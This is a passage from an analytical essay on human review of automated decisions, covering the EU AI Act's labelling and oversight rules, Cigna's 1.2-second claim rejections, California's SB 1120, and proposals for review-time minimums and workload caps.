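Fines could be a weak deterrent against sham review, as a rough calculation shows. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A local newspaper with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €60,000. Suppose it publishes 20 AI-written stories a day on 300 days a year, and pays its editors €30 an hour. Spending one minute reviewing each story instead of 15 would save it about €42,000 a year. If it considered only money, it would skimp on review unless it thought the yearly chance of the maximum fine was above 70%. It could avoid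 both the review and the risk of a fine by labelling the stories, so its temptation to skimp depends on how much it expects to lose from a label.

The Media and Journalism Research Center is studying how European newsrooms apply the rule. Its project description, *Who has to say it was AI?*, explains that outsiders cannot establish whether a newsroom complies, because an article without a label may be a journalist's own work, fall outside the rule or have passed a proper review. The researchers do not use AI detectors, which they consider unreliable.

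*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used automatic detection on about 250,000 articles and flagged roughly 9% of recent ones as partly or wholly AI-generated, with particularly high rates in smaller local papers. Some of those flags may be wrong, and most of these papers had no legal duty to disclose AI use. But if small European papers use AI as often, the rule will depend heavily on newsrooms with few people to review articles.

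#### Should review remove the label at all?

Before the rule applied, Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues argued in *AI-generated journalism* (2024) that the exception could leave the rule covering almost nothing, since news organisations exercise some editorial control over nearly everything they publish. They proposed exempting a reviewed text only if a journalist had substantially transformed it. In their view, readers are entitled to know who wrote an article even when it is accurate. In their Dutch survey, people wanted this information whether or not the topic was controversial.

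The Commission did not adopt that test. Its guidelines let an editor who checks every fact and changes nothing publish without a label. This makes sense if the aim is to protect readers from errors, because fact-checking does this better than a label, but it does not help readers who simply want to know whether AI wrote the text. A publisher could serve both aims by reviewing and labeling the text, but the law gives it no reason to do both.

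Article 50 also requires labels on deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made images, audio or video that could pass for authentic, even if a human has reviewed them. Platforms that only host such material are not its deployers. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) counted about 130 million removals of items classed as synthetic media that platforms reported in the EU between September 2023 and April 2026, compared with 1.4 million labels. The platforms may have removed many of those items for other reasons, and may label other items without reporting it.

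### Article 14 and the power to intervene

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. It requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it, but does not generally require a person to approve each output.

The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law names. The article also requires that they be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

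People can know about a bias and still be influenced by it. Warnings about a chatbot's flattery did not clearly reduce its influence, and a reviewer who has taken a course on automation bias may likewise keep approving wrong outputs. A supplier could meet the wording of Article 14 with clear instructions and a working stop button, without showing that anyone uses the button at the right time.

The article has stricter rules for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. *Article 14*, an online guide to the provision, explains that nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can lead to someone being detained.

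None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, together with the rule on published text, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready.

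### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

American health insurers already had rules requiring a doctor's judgement. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna's software, PxDx, flagged claims from doctors and clinics when the procedure did not match a diagnosis on the company's list. A company doctor then signed the rejections.

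Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could submit 50 rejections at once in about ten seconds, without opening the patients' files.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours, the full working time of about 30 doctors for those two months.

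Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it checked billing codes for common, low-cost procedures and helped the company pay doctors faster. It also said the checks took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. That timing limits the harm, but patients may still have to pay the bill if their insurer rejects a claim. One patient in the report faced a charge of about $350 for a vitamin D test.

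This kind of sign-off has almost the same effect as an automatic block. Cigna's best argument is that a doctor has little to add when two codes plainly do not match, but then the signature only makes the result look like a medical decision. If the claims did need medical judgement, a doctor could not exercise it in 1.2 seconds.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including claims based on insurance plans that called for a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The ruling did not decide whether Cigna broke the law.

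### California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software used in these reviews may not base its conclusions only on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect the software.

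The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing that a system like PxDx is too simple to be AI. It restricts refusals, but software can still approve care. This directs clinicians' time to the decisions that can hurt patients, much as the EU's rule on social media complaints reserves human review for users who object.

SB 1120 lists what the reviewer must consider, so a doctor who signs 50 rejections without opening a file would violate it. But the law sets no minimum review time or caseload limit, so a regulator would still need records of what each doctor opened and read. It also doesn't cover the many employer health plans that federal law exempts from state insurance rules.

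### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that the policies fail in two ways. First, they require people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes without overruling it when it is right, which people mostly cannot do. Second, by assuming that people can do this, the policies make it acceptable to use flawed algorithms that governments might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Blame for errors then falls on the employee who approved the output, while the officials who chose the system and the company that sold it escape scrutiny.

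The first claim fits much of the evidence on reviewers, such as the study in which physicians missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages. But a reviewer who catches a third of the errors still prevents some harm, and results vary with the task and the design. Poor average performance does not show that an operator should remove reviewers, but it is a reason to measure what they catch before relying on them.

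The second claim is harder to test because it concerns what governments would have done without an oversight rule. Cigna is not a government, but its case illustrates the mechanism. Doctors' signatures allowed the company to describe large numbers of software-driven rejections as medical decisions. Article 50 carries a similar risk because a nominal review removes the need for a label without correcting the errors.

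Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then be able to examine that justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm.

### Requiring evidence that review works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist is cheap but can completely miss ineffective oversight. Cigna, for example, could have ticked boxes for a qualified doctor, an opportunity to reject the software's suggestion and a signature on every decision.

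An experiment could use planted errors, as the test of physicians did, but a small test would give an imprecise result. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 46% to 74%. A regulator would also have to keep reviewers from knowing which items were tests. The paper argues for the proposal but does not test it, and the experiments on reviewers do not show whether a legal duty to supply such evidence would improve reviewers' work.

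### Minimum review time

A minimum review time would rule out reviews like Cigna's. Under Lijo's model of checking, described earlier, if a wrongful rejection takes a minute to find on average, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds has about a 2% chance of finding it, and one who spends two minutes has about an 86% chance. These figures assume that the doctor is checking the file the whole time, but a doctor could meet the minimum by leaving the file open without reading it.

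The best support for such a rule is indirect. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who are allowed less time for each application after a promotion. Once promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This is good evidence that cutting time weakens review, but it does not test a legal minimum. The advertising study also suggested that more time may not be enough by itself.

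A single minimum review time would also suit some decisions badly. Two minutes is more than enough for a duplicate bill but far too short for a disputed cancer treatment. A regulator could set different minimums for different kinds of decision, or require insurers to publish how long their doctors spend on each.

### A cap on what reviewers receive

Naito's 2026 proposal, Flow-by-Flow, would limit how much work reaches reviewers. Like the model described earlier, it is meant for places where anyone can submit material. The system would estimate the work in each submission from features that software can count, without judging the content. A patent application with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references would use far more of the limit than one with three claims and ten pages. Once submissions reach the limit, a submitter could still add more but would have to wait. The delay would be tied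 to the submitter's identity, so they could not avoid it by opening new accounts.

The argument for a cap depends on how the load grows. In Naito's model, adding reviewers only postpones overload if the load keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year. With 30% annual growth and fixed capacity, even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones overload by 11.4 years, because growth resumes from the lower level. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time until overload, and if the load stops growing while capacity is still sufficient, overload never happens.

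Nobody has tested the full design in a real institution. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed values, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. In most runs, that advantage disappeared if the effect on the load faded within about six years. A cruder version is already in use. In 2026, a large archive of research papers limited each submitter to two papers a month, regardless of how much work each paper requires. Waiting also harms people with urgent cases, and Naito acknowledges problems of fairness and timely access.

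An insurer could apply a cap more easily, because its own software decides how many claims to flag. At two minutes each, a doctor can review about 240 claims in an eight-hour day. The rule would also have to specify what happens to claims beyond that number. If the insurer could reject them automatically or leave them waiting, the cap would protect the doctor's time but leave the patient worse off. If the insurer had to pay any claim that no doctor had time to review, it would have a reason to flag only the claims most likely to be wrong, or to hire more doctors.
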